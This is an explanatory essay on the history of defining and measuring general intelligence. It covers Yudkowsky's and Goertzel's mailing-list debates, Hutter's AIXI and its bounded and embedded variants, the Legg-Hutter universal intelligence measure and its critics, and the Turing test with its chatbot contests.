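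Yudkowsky showed how the levels work together by asking readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with a bulb-like base and smoothed edges. To form this image, his mind had to apply the triangle's shape but not its colour, turn a flat figure into a solid one, notice that sharp glass cuts people, and round off the edges. He estimated that this took less than a second. He offered the example as an illustration, not as evidence, because people cannot observe most of the process in themselves. In terms of his levels, "triangular" and "light bulb" are concepts, their combination is a thought, and the picture appears in the visual modality. Working out whether a factory could sell such a bulb would take deliberation.

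Yudkowsky thought AI's most damaging mistake was to build the upper levels without the lower ones. Engineers who did not know how a computer adds might try to give it arithmetic by storing each sum as a separate fact, which would take about eighteen billion billion entries for pairs of 32-bit numbers. He thought many projects treated common sense similarly, by storing words and the links between them. If someone replaced every word in such a network with a random name, nobody could tell whether a given item had once meant "hamburger" or "chair". Murray's program, in which the concept of a robot was a numbered entry with a tag leading to a word, would fail this test.

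However, an inspector could use Yudkowsky's five levels to find something missing from a design, but not to certify the design as complete. Yudkowsky insisted that a project needed the *right* five layers, with the right concepts and the right thoughts, to succeed. He also accepted that an AI might depart from the human plan, and that the quality of the resulting intelligence mattered more than the means. So his chapter is best read as a theory of how general intelligence works. It still needs a definition of general intelligence, which he supplied while arguing with Goertzel.

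### The argument on SL4

By April 2002 people on SL4 were discussing a draft of the chapter, including the meaning of "perception." Goertzel took it to mean processing what comes in from the outside world. Yudkowsky used it much more broadly, to include the mind's perception of its own contents. One of his examples was an experiment in which rats learned to press one lever after two flashes or two sounds, and another after four flashes or four sounds. When they got two flashes and two sounds together, they pressed the lever for four. Yudkowsky inferred that they had a sense of number that was not tied to sight or hearing, and he thought people's abstract ideas depended on imagery of this kind.

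Goertzel tested this with an example from mathematics, the class of functions on the interval from −5 to 5 whose third derivative stays between 0 and 1. He asked how he could have *learned* a concept that he had just invented. Yudkowsky replied that it wasn't much of a concept until it had a name, and suggested "dodomorphic fizzbin". Goertzel objected that he had nameless concepts all the time. He complained that Yudkowsky was using words in slightly nonstandard ways without defining them explicitly enough. He said people throughout cognitive science and serious AI did the same and talked past each other, which he considered one reason progress was so slow.

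The more important disagreement was about what makes intelligence general. Yudkowsky distinguished a *generic* process, which anyone can apply to any problem, from a *general* one, which actually solves many kinds of problem. He considered evolution and neural networks generic. Goertzel replied that such methods had a kind of general intelligence but used too many resources. Goertzel's definition was much the same as in January, except that he now wrote of solving complex problems instead of achieving complex goals.

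In *Patterns and intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) traced the dispute to two notions of a pattern. Goertzel defined a pattern as a simpler representation of something. In his mathematics, the complexity c(X) of a string X of ones and zeros is the size of the smallest program that produces it. A million alternating ones and zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. The extra program length needed to produce X once G is available is c(X|G). G contributes to general intelligence if c(X|G) is smaller than c(X) for a very broad range of Xs.

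Yudkowsky wanted to measure how much *computing* G saves, not how much program length. In his chess example, Deep Blue's procedure is much simpler than whatever goes on in Kasparov's head, so the machine has the stronger chess patterns if simplicity is the measure. But the two were about equally good, and Yudkowsky put Kasparov's search at 1.8 moves per second and Deep Blue's at 2 billion. Most accounts put the machine nearer 200 million positions per second, but the argument holds with either figure. Yudkowsky counted Kasparov's knowledge as the stronger pattern because it made the game enormously easier for him.

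Yudkowsky turned this into a definition on 15 April. He imagined a system that has to get from a point P in a space of possible solutions to a better point Q, and defined the distance between them as the computing power needed to get there. General intelligence, in his definition, is "system complexity and knowledge that renders tractable a wide variety of problem spaces" and that also makes acquiring expertise tractable.

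He explained why recognising partial progress matters. Suppose a combination lock has two dials with 1,000 positions each. Someone who learns nothing until both dials are right may have to try all 1,000 × 1,000 combinations, or a million. If the first dial clicks at the correct position, they need at most 1,000 + 1,000 tries, or 2,000. In the same way, a mind that can tell when it is getting closer to a solution can add up the tries needed for each step instead of multiplying them.

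Goertzel regarded this as a special case of his own definition, because he allowed "simplicity" to mean a short running time as well as a short program. Yudkowsky argued the reverse. In practice, they were debating whether the definition of intelligence should include the computing resources a system uses, or whether efficiency is a separate matter. The formal version of goal achievement treats efficiency as separate, so a program that tries every possibility on an unimaginably large computer can be extremely intelligent. Yudkowsky and Wang both considered resource use part of what the word meant. Yudkowsky's version at least suggests a way to compare two systems without looking inside them, which is to give both the same varied problems and measure how much computing each one needs.

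On 4 May Yudkowsky offered a cultural explanation for the misunderstandings. He saw himself as coming from the brain-science side of cognitive science and Goertzel as coming from the computer-science side, where people traditionally separate perception from thinking. But he did not believe this explained most of the dispute. Goertzel had recalled that once he and Wang worked out a common language, about 75% of their differences disappeared and the other 25% came down to intuition. Yudkowsky guessed that a common language would remove only 25%, or even 15%, of his own differences with Goertzel, because he thought Goertzel was "doing everything wrong".

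### Four candidates

The table compares the definitions by applying each one to a fungus, Deep Blue, an educated adult and a current AI agent. An agent here means a language model connected to software that lets it search for information, run programs and work through a task in many steps. The model's network usually stops changing when training ends, before release, though the agent can still keep notes as people use it.

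| Definition | Fungus | Deep Blue | Educated adult | Current AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel: complex goals in complex environments | Unclear, because someone has to decide what its goals are; a low degree at most | Low degree: one hard goal in one tidy environment | High degree | Substantial degree, depending on which goals count |
| Molloy: solving problems and answering questions | No, because it answers no questions | Unclear: it solves only chess problems | Yes | Yes |
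| Hales: recognising or extrapolating novelty, then learning | Unclear: it adjusts to new conditions, but may have no reasoning structures | No: it handles new positions without learning from them | Yes | Unclear: it handles much that is new, but may keep only notes |
| Wang: adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources | Unclear: its resources are scarce, but it may not learn | No: its designers fixed the method | Yes | Unclear: it takes on new tasks, but most of its learning came earlier |
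| Yudkowsky: the right supersystem on five levels | No: it has no concepts or deliberation | No: it relies on one kind of search | Yes, since the theory is modelled on people | Unclear: researchers would have to find equivalent levels inside it |
| Voss: the ability to learn anything | No | No: people programmed its skill | Yes | Unclear: it has many skills, but may not acquire new ones unaided |

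The adult meets every definition, so facts about ordinary people cannot show which definition is best. The agent is much more useful for telling the definitions apart. It clearly qualifies under Molloy's definition and qualifies to a fairly high degree under Goertzel's. Whether it qualifies under those of Hales, Wang and Voss depends on two questions that a benchmark score would not settle: whether learning before release counts, and whether written notes are a kind of learning.

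The agent poses a different problem for Yudkowsky. A fairly generic procedure trains its neural network, and he had warned that generic processes usually solve only a small fraction of cases. But he also accepted that evolution, itself a generic process, had produced human intelligence using vast resources. Training may build specialised structure inside the network, as evolution did in the brain. If so, he could have been right about what a mind needs but underestimated how much of it generic training would supply.

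### The quarrel of 2007

Five years after the SL4 thread, members of the AGI list were still arguing about the word "intelligence". On 26 April 2007, Richard Loosemore challenged anyone to define it without relying on human intelligence and without making one of three mistakes. The first was circularity, where a definition used a term that only an intelligent observer could interpret. The second was being so broad that the definition covered an algorithm that optimised "ANYTHING WHATSOEVER". The third was using pure mathematics, as Hutter did, which Loosemore thought was as meaningless as defining a unicorn in terms of measure theory.

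Wang responded to the challenge in the message of 15 May that Tintner quoted. He granted that it takes intelligence to recognise a goal. But he argued that people need intelligence to form any concept, so by that standard every definition is circular, and "goal" is at least simpler and clearer than "intelligence". He agreed with Loosemore's objection to overly broad definitions, since calling every computer intelligent would make the label useless. He thought the complaint about Hutter confused being formal with being unrealistic. Because a formal definition can describe a system with finite resources, he objected to Hutter's unrealistic assumptions rather than the mathematics.

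Mike Tintner, another member of the list, replied that they needed two definitions, one covering the basic problems that existing AI could handle and one covering problems that only people and AGI could. He matched these to psychologists' "crystallised" and "fluid" intelligence, which he treated as the same distinction as "convergent" and "divergent", although psychologists usually keep the two pairs apart. His example of ordinary adaptive intelligence was fitting an awkward set of things into a suitcase, and his example of true creativity was Archimedes' method of measuring an irregular solid. He also thought it would take an AGI to write an essay on the causes of the French Revolution. That turned out to be a poor marker, because language models now write such essays on request and people still disagree about whether they are AGI.

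While writing the message, Tintner noticed that he had argued himself into denying that generality distinguished AGI from AI. People who learn one basic kind of problem, such as spelling, can go on to learn very different ones, so even the basic kind of human intelligence is general. He decided that AGI needed the ability to cope when it did not know how to deal with its own uncertainty. This did not persuade Wang, who had already distinguished five goals that people pursued under the name "AI" and did not think that a working definition, whose purpose is to guide one research programme, had to cover the other goals.

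Wang's later paper helps explain why such arguments rarely end. Wang borrowed four requirements for a good definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had used them for probability: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness for research, and simplicity. Goertzel's definition is simple, but if Molloy was right about the fungus, it strays from ordinary usage. Yudkowsky's theory gives designers a great deal of guidance but is less simple. Wang acknowledged in 2007 that his own definition differed on the surface from what people then meant by "intelligence". He thought researchers usually agreed that all four requirements were relevant, but each had to choose how much weight to give them, and no experiment could settle that choice.

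The debaters agreed to some extent. In the preface to their 2007 book, Goertzel and Pennachin conceded that general intelligence was not fully well defined, but they gave it a loose meaning that combined several of the earlier proposals: solving varied complex problems, learning to solve new ones, and having a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in AGI Research*, reported that nearly all AGI researchers treated intelligence as a whole and not as a set of separate parts. But this did not give them a shared definition, and Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, was still looking for one that avoided both "excessive mathematical generality" and "excessive anthropomorphism".

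The best case for convergence is a collection of some 70 definitions that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. They condensed the common features into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is very close to Goertzel's wording. But Legg and Hutter were also developing a formal theory based on goal achievement, and Wang rejected their approach because it left out the limits on knowledge and resources that he considered essential. His later paper cited a 2018 survey that had identified hundreds of definitions, and he still found none that was widely accepted. Many of these are surely rewordings of one another, so the number exaggerates the disagreement. But Goertzel and Wang, who had worked at the same company and understood each other's views well, still disagreed about whether a machine with unlimited resources could count as intelligent.

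## Did AIXI solve the problem in theory?

Goertzel and Wang could argue in some detail about a machine with unlimited resources because Marcus Hutter, of the Swiss research institute IDSIA, had worked out the mathematics of one. He introduced AIXI in 2000 as a model of an agent that does as well as possible in any environment a computer could simulate. In his review *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) called it a "sound and complete mathematical model" of a superintelligent agent.

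AIXI comes closer than anything else in the debate to solving AI in theory. Hutter specified the design exactly and proved theorems about it. But no computer can run AIXI, and it is optimal only relative to a set of starting weights that somebody has to choose.

### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI consists of an agent and an environment that take turns. At each step the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's only goal is to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of m steps. People have to express anything they want from the agent as rewards, so a chess environment might give 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

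If the agent knew exactly how its environment worked, it could simply calculate the best plan. AIXI is a procedure for an agent that doesn't know:

1. It considers every environment that some program could simulate. These include chess, a stock market, and a world that pays a reward only on prime-numbered days.
2. It gives each environment a starting weight of 2<sup>−K</sup>. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, the same quantity that Goertzel wrote as c(X). An environment with a K of 10 gets a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight.
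3. After each step, it multiplies every weight by the probability that the environment in question had given to what actually happened. An environment that ruled out the latest observation drops to zero.
4. It looks ahead to the end of its lifetime, considering each action it could take, each response it could get, its best action after that response, and so on. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

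The first three steps follow Ray Solomonoff's earlier theory of prediction, and the preference for short programs is a mathematical form of Occam's razor. Hutter added the choice of actions. In slightly simplified notation, the rule that Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give for the action at step k is to pick the a(k) that achieves

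max<sub>a(k)</sub> Σ<sub>e(k)</sub> … max<sub>a(m)</sub> Σ<sub>e(m)</sub> [r(k) + … + r(m)] × ξ(e(1)…e(m) | a(1)…a(m))

Here a stands for an action, r for a reward and e for an observation together with its reward. The Greek letter ξ, or "xi", is the weighted average of all the environments' predictions, and it gives AIXI the second half of its name. The max and Σ signs alternate because the agent looks ahead by picking the best of its own actions (max) and averaging over the environment's responses (Σ), which it doesn't control.

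Suppose an agent has a red button and a blue button, makes two presses, and considers only three environments. The program lengths (K) are unrealistically short to keep the arithmetic simple. In environment A (K = 3), red always gives a reward of 1 and blue gives nothing. In B (K = 4), blue always gives 1 and red gives nothing. In C (K = 5), red gives a reward on the first press and blue on the second. The weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, which give probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

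Red gives a reward on the first press in A and C, so the chance of a reward is 5/7. If the agent gets one, it can rule out B, and pressing red again has an expected reward of 4/5. If it doesn't, only B remains, and blue is certain to give a reward. Starting with red therefore has an expected total reward of 5/7 + (5/7 × 4/5) + (2/7 × 1), or about 1.57. Starting with blue has an expected total of 2/7 + (2/7 × 1) + (5/7 × 4/5), or about 1.14, so AIXI presses red.

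AIXI learns because the true environment has some weight from the start. However strange that environment is, the average gives the agent's experience at least 2<sup>−K</sup> times the probability that the true environment gives it. K therefore limits the total error that AIXI's predictions can accumulate. This guarantee applies only to the actions AIXI takes, so if it never presses a button, it may never find out what the button does.

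No computer can carry out the procedure. Establishing K for an environment requires showing that no shorter program produces it, but some of the shorter programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. Wyeth and Hutter add that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment on its list, so no environment on the list can contain AIXI itself.

### The bounded version

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007), first issued as a technical report in January 2003, also describes a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. This version, AIXItl, considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t computing steps to choose each action. Each program is a candidate agent that proposes an action and estimates the reward it will lead to. AIXItl first searches for proofs that a candidate never overestimates that reward. At each step, it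 runs the candidates that have such a proof and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate.

Hutter showed that AIXItl is more intelligent, by his measure, than any other agent within the same limits on time (t) and length (l). It needs computing time of the order of t × 2<sup>l</sup> for each action, because there are about 2<sup>l</sup> programs to try and each can take t steps. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can have performed no more than 10<sup>120</sup> elementary operations in its history. Since 2<sup>400</sup> is about 2.6 × 10<sup>120</sup>, AIXItl would exceed that total in choosing one action if it considered programs of 400 bits, the length of 50 characters of text.

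Goertzel nevertheless thought the result highly significant. He explained why to the AGI list in November 2002, in an exchange that Hutter later excerpted on his website as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. Goertzel argued that Hutter had described a program that would be intelligent, given enough time and memory, under any definition in which intelligence means maximising some quantity while interacting with a changing environment. His own definition, based on achieving complex goals, was one of these. In his view, building AGI was therefore basically a matter of using less time and memory.

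His summary of AIXItl was right in outline, but it differs from Hutter's result in three ways:

- Goertzel said that AIXItl was as intelligent as any program up to a certain length. Hutter also limited the rivals' computing time. A short program that runs for far longer than t steps might do better.
- Goertzel said that AIXItl matched its rivals "within a constant multiplicative factor and a constant additive factor". In Hutter's result, the large factor applies to computing time and not to intelligence.
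- The factor 2<sup>l</sup> is constant only after someone has chosen l. It doubles with every bit that they add.

Goertzel probably had the right idea, because he went on to attribute the factors to the overhead of trying every other program first. He also left out the role of proofs. AIXItl won't use even an excellent candidate program unless it can find a proof that the program doesn't overestimate its own expected reward.

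The conclusion that only efficiency remains is correct for the definitions that Goertzel had in mind, but it is weaker than it sounds. Chess was solved in the same sense long before Deep Blue, since anyone could describe a program that searches every possible game to the end. The whole difficulty was to play well without doing so. Wang would not have accepted the premise, because he did not count a search through every possibility as intelligent. Goertzel acknowledged that his argument had no force for people whose idea of intelligence did not fit his general form, and that it could not rule out a version of Roger Penrose's view, in which AGI is possible in principle on ordinary computers but practical only on hardware that exploits unknown physics.

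Goertzel thought AIXItl was not a good way to build anything, and described the work as "more exciting theoretically than pragmatically". Another participant, apparently Rogers, replied that the amount of computation required "isn't as bad as it seems". He accepted that it grows exponentially, but estimated that the exponent could be small enough for human-level AGI on silicon. He didn't give the exponent or say how he had estimated it, so nobody on the list could check the estimate.

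Goertzel also argued that any finite system can solve only a vanishing share of the problems that mathematics can state, and only a very small share of those in the universe if it holds much less information than the universe does. Rogers had suggested that a well-designed system could tune itself to the problems it regularly met, as people do. Goertzel agreed that this would help but pointed out that it could not remove the limit. The limit applies equally to people, so general intelligence can't mean the ability to solve every problem, or even most of them. A definition has to give some problems more importance than others, and AIXI does this through the weights.

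### A game against a copy

In February 2003 Yudkowsky told the AGI list that he had found a fair and physically possible task that people could solve and AIXItl could not. The task was a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy of the player. Legg at first guessed that it involved Gödel statements, which are true but unprovable within a particular formal system. Yudkowsky thought that AIXItl would do well at those, because after a few punishments it would work out how the examiner was marking the answers.

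In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, the expected reward is 1 + 4p for defecting and 3p for cooperating. Defecting is better for every value of p, so an agent that treats the other player's choice as independent of its own will defect. Two copies of AIXItl would both defect and get 1 each. But identical copies in identical situations always make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each or 1 each. A person who realised this could cooperate and get 3.

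AIXItl can't work out its copy's choice by simulating it either. The copy takes about t × 2<sup>l</sup> steps to choose an action, while each program that AIXItl considers can run for only t steps. Over many rounds, AIXItl might learn that the other player's moves always matched its own, so the argument is most convincing for a single round.

Yudkowsky explained the underlying principle, which he called the "Golden Law", to the Extropians that May. He argued that since similar decision processes produce similar outputs wherever they run, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of all of them at once. He was replying to Hal Finney, who had described what he believed to be the consensus of game theorists, that cooperating is irrational even when it leads to a higher payoff. Yudkowsky disagreed with that consensus, but his challenge to AIXItl doesn't depend on who was right about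 the word "rational", because he had defined success purely as reward.

This doesn't contradict Hutter's theorems, because they don't cover the game. The environments in AIXI's list respond only to what the agent does. In Yudkowsky's game the environment also depends on which program is playing, since a different agent would face a different copy. The example shows that doing as well as possible in every computable environment is different from doing as well as possible in every situation a physical machine could be in. Someone could still object that few machines will ever play against themselves, and that a critic can always pick a game that a particular design will play badly.

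The exchange also shows that AIXI's complete definition gives it an advantage over the other designs on the list. Yudkowsky said that when he criticised a designer's informal ideas, the designer could always reply that the finished system would have some feature to deal with the problem, much as Murray had answered Held. Nobody could defend AIXI by promising a feature that its definition lacked.

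A forum post, *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, describes a game that doesn't involve copies. The player sees a random-looking string of 512 bits, h, and presses 0 or 1. The game then shows the 256-bit string, s, that it used to calculate h with a standard scrambling function that is practically impossible to reverse. Pressing 1 always pays a dollar, whatever the strings are.

A person would soon ignore the strings, but they cause trouble for AIXItl, apparently because it assigns weights to explanations of everything it has observed. The shortest explanation of the latest h contains s, because storing s takes about half as many bits as storing h. Explanations that contain s get nearly all the weight, but AIXItl would have to reverse the function to find them before the game reveals s, so it can't prove what they imply about the buttons.

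### Putting the agent inside its world

Yudkowsky's broader objection was that AIXI is outside the world it is learning about. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* describes this as a "Cartesian barrier" through which only sensory data and actions can pass. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but is in no danger from the game. But a real machine's processor can overheat, and a robot could cut its own power cable. AIXI could learn that its rewards stop after a certain action, but it cannot represent an event that damages the process by which it chooses.

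Researchers have tried several ways to remove the barrier. In 2015 a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, expanded AIXI's list to include environments that can consult a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The resulting agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its list can include worlds that contain agents like itself. A program can approximate such an oracle more closely the longer it runs. Wyeth and Hutter call this version excellent and perhaps underappreciated, but concede that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

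Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest, treating the agent as just some of the bits in the computation that makes up the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to cover every problem that arises because an agent is part of the world, but they doubt that anyone can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

Wyeth and Hutter's own paper examines the simplest change, which other researchers had usually assumed, without proof, would fail. Ordinary AIXI predicts observations and rewards and takes its own actions as given. The changed version, "Joint AIXI", predicts its actions too, as if one program were producing the whole history. Wyeth and Hutter tested it on perhaps the easiest environment possible, in which the agent presses 0 or 1 and receives a reward equal to the number it pressed.

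They proved that for some sequences of presses, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the rewards it has seen falls towards zero, even though each reward repeats the previous press. This can happen because joint AIXI also treats every press as evidence about which program is running. An unusual enough sequence can shift weight to programs that predict the presses well but the rewards badly.

This result does limited damage, since no program can generate the sequences in question and joint AIXI might never choose one itself. The model's probabilities also don't quite add up to 1, because some programs stop producing output. When Wyeth and Hutter rescaled them to add up to 1, joint AIXI learned every deterministic environment, whatever the sequence of presses. They left open whether it can learn environments that involve chance. So 25 years after Hutter introduced AIXI, he and Wyeth were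 still working out how the simplest version that is part of its own world would behave.

### A score for every agent

AIXI maximises expected reward, but this makes it intelligent only if that expected reward is a good measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter tried to show that it is. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), they set out to turn their informal definition of intelligence, achieving goals in a wide range of environments, into a measure. They developed the measure at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted it to apply to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. The measure uses rewards because an examiner can't explain a task to a dog, or to many machines, but can reward the right behaviour.

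The score of an agent π is

V(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

where μ runs through all the computable environments and V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score is between 0 and 1 as well. Legg and Hutter told a French magazine that Deep Blue would score very low, because it would be useless outside its own environment, as Fievet (2005), in *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, reported. Legg described the reaction to the measure as very positive and said that its critics mostly objected in principle to defining intelligence with a formula.

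AIXI gets the highest possible score on the measure, but this isn't independent evidence that it is intelligent. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the ordering of agents that Hutter had used to define AIXI's optimality, so AIXI and the measure use the same weights. The measure also can't be used directly as a test, because nobody can compute K in general or run an agent in infinitely many environments.

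A more serious difficulty is that K depends on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. Each universal computer has its own instruction set, so an environment that takes 3 bits to describe on one may take 5 on another. By a well-known theorem, the values of K on any two reference machines differ by no more than a fixed number of bits, whatever the environment. Legg and Hutter therefore thought it acceptable to simply pick a machine, but cautioned that the choice could affect how agents compare.

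Even a small difference can matter a lot. In an invented example, a specialist earns the full reward in one environment and nothing in two others, while a generalist does fairly well in all three.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Generalist's reward | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | | |
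| K on machine X (weight) | 2 (0.25) | 3 (0.125) | 5 (0.03125) | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| K on machine Y (weight) | 4 (0.0625) | 2 (0.25) | 3 (0.125) | 0.0625 | 0.281 |

The specialist has a slightly higher intelligence score on machine X, but the generalist's score is more than four times the specialist's on machine Y. The agents behave identically on both machines, and no value of K differs by more than 2 bits between them. The theorem limits the difference in K, but each weight depends exponentially on K, so a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 1,000.

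Hibbard proved that someone can choose the machine to favour any environment they like. He modified an ordinary machine so that the one-digit program "1" produces the favoured environment and every other program needs a long row of zeros in front of it. The favoured environment then has a K of 1 and a weight of 1/2, and enough zeros make the combined weight of all the others as small as the builder wants. If the builder favours environment 1 and keeps the others' combined weight to 0.01, the specialist scores at least 0.5 and the generalist at most 0.26.

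Even AIXI can lose to a rival when the machine used to weight environments changes. Hibbard described an environment that contains a table of what AIXI would do in its first n steps. The environment gives AIXI no reward at any of those steps and gives a particular rival the full reward. On a new machine that gives this environment half the weight, the rival can outscore the AIXI built for the original machine, provided that early rewards count for most of the total.

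One response is to allow only simple reference machines, which is reasonable as a practical convention but doesn't make the measure objective. Hibbard's machine, with its special program and its row of zeros, does look contrived. However, a machine's complexity depends on the language people use to describe it, so the choice of language raises the same question.

Giving all environments equal weight doesn't work either. Hibbard considered environments that have a fixed, finite number of states and never return to the same state, and weighted them equally. For each one that gives a high reward for some action in some state, there is another that is identical except that it gives a low reward there. These differences cancel out, so every agent gets the same intelligence score, whether it plans carefully or acts at random. Agents can get different scores only if the measure gives more weight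 to environments in which the past helps predict the future.

Hibbard also questioned whether simple environments should carry the most weight. Occam's razor favours short programs as explanations, but here the programs are the environments used to test an agent, and longer ones are usually harder. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, a few lucky moves early in a simple environment can add more to an agent's score than mastering a very difficult one.

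Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, with a minimum and a maximum length and with numerical operations built in. The environments would then vary smoothly, as much of the physical world does, and an agent could learn from similar cases. His proposal is closer to a practical test, but he acknowledged that it relies on intuitions that people developed by using their minds in the physical world. Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid such a human standard.

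Hutter later helped strengthen the objection. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that an AIXI built for one reference machine can score near the minimum on another. They called their results "entirely negative" and concluded that Legg and Hutter's measure is entirely subjective.

They also showed that a bad choice of machine can affect what AIXI does, as well as how it scores. Suppose most of the starting weight goes to environments in which pressing anything except the red button ends all rewards forever. As long as red keeps giving reasonably good rewards, AIXI will keep pressing it. It never tries the blue button, so it never gets the evidence that would rule those environments out. The guarantee that AIXI learns still holds, because AIXI accurately predicts the results of pressing red.

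Hutter also made a weaker claim, that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, so the property doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent. Even an agent that only ever presses a red button has it, because some environment rewards exactly what that agent does.

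Two years later, Leike and Hutter (2017) could name only one nontrivial standard of optimality that did not depend on such a choice. An agent meets it if the gap between its expected future reward and the best possible, averaged over time, shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. AIXI can fail this standard because it may stop exploring too early. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp meets it by adding periods in which it acts only to gain information. But the standard applies only in the long run, so an agent could perform badly for a billion years and still meet it.

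## Can conversation or IQ tests show general intelligence?

Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score for a real machine, so people checking a claim need tests they can run. The debaters of the early 2000s had two, conversation and IQ tests, both based on how people judge one another. A small program scored close to the human average on IQ tests in 2003, and language models were passing for human in typed conversation by 2025. Neither success establishes general intelligence, because both tests depend on assumptions that are reasonable for people but often false for machines.

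### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed replacing it with one that an experiment could answer, starting with a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then imagined a machine taking the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often.

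Typing hides the players' looks and voices, while the questions can cover almost any subject. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum 34,957 + 70,764. The player takes about 30 seconds over the sum and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine pretending to be a man therefore has to hide its speed and accuracy, and a slow, wrong answer helps it do so.

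Turing intended success in the imitation game as evidence of thinking, but did not treat failure as evidence against it. He conceded that a machine might think very differently from a person and so play badly. He called this a very strong objection, but said it need not trouble anybody if a machine did play well.

Turing also predicted that in about 50 years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate forecast about machines around the year 2000, though people often treat the 70% and the five minutes as the pass mark. The criterion itself was the comparison with the game between a man and a woman, and Turing didn't specify how long the test should last or how to choose the interrogators.

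Organisers therefore had to fill in the details. The best-known attempt was the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that the American businessman Hugh Loebner set up in the early 1990s. It gave a bronze medal to the program that the judges found most humanlike, so a program could win without fooling anyone. Richard Wallace's chatbot A.L.I.C.E. won in 2000, 2001 and 2004. It matched what the judges typed against a large stock of patterns and replies that people had written. Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, recalled that programs had to simulate human typing errors to fool the judges, and that this perhaps mattered more than intelligence.

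Others made the test easier by choosing someone easier to imitate. In March 2001 a company called Ai announced that its program Hal had passed an "Infant Turing Test" by conversing like an 18-month-old child. A journalist asked the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad whether this was news. Harnad (2001) replied in *Re: Turing Test question* that Hal was interesting as an early model, but that there was no Turing test for infants, just as there was none for worms or dogs. He also noted that 18-month-olds are poor at writing letters. To pass, he argued, a system had to do everything a real person can do, indistinguishably and "for a lifetime, if necessary". He thought this would require a robot.

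Harnad was right about Hal, since a program that only has to match a toddler's few words has little to get right. But his version of the test would last a lifetime, so nobody could finish giving it, and it works better as a definition than as a procedure.

### Must an aircraft pass for a bird?

In August 2002 Christopher Whipple sent the Extropians a remark by Luc Steels, who built robots that developed their own languages. Steels considered the Turing test "completely fake". He compared it to requiring a flying machine to be indistinguishable from a bird, when aeroplanes fly well without flapping their wings. Hales, whose reply included the dog test, thought the Turing test might lead designers to produce a gifted charlatan that understood nothing about people. He preferred to ask whether a machine's senses and brain structure gave it a humanlike experience of the world, which he thought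 would be much easier to check.

The comparison with birds is a good argument against imitation as a research goal, because a team that spends its time imitating typing errors is not making its program more capable. It is also a good argument against dismissing a machine because it fails the test, but Turing had already accepted that point. It is a weaker argument against his actual claim, because an aircraft that passed for a bird in every respect, including in the air, would be flying. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, counts the complaint about imitation among six common criticisms he considers unfair to Turing. He traces all six largely to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and whose reading of the test became influential.

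Things that pass for a bird without flying are a problem for Turing's test. A painted decoy on a pond can fool anyone who looks only briefly and from a distance. If an unintelligent program could pass for a person in the same way, passing the test would not even be good evidence of intelligence.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that such programs were possible. He first pointed out that judges might reject an intelligent machine because its thinking seemed machine-like, or accept a mindless one because they were gullible.

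ELIZA was his example of the second mistake. One version took only 200 lines of code. The program imitated a psychiatrist by looking for ranked key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, "father" outranked "everybody", and the program asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It also stored sentences containing "my" and returned to them when it found no key word. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block noted, however, that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore its limits.

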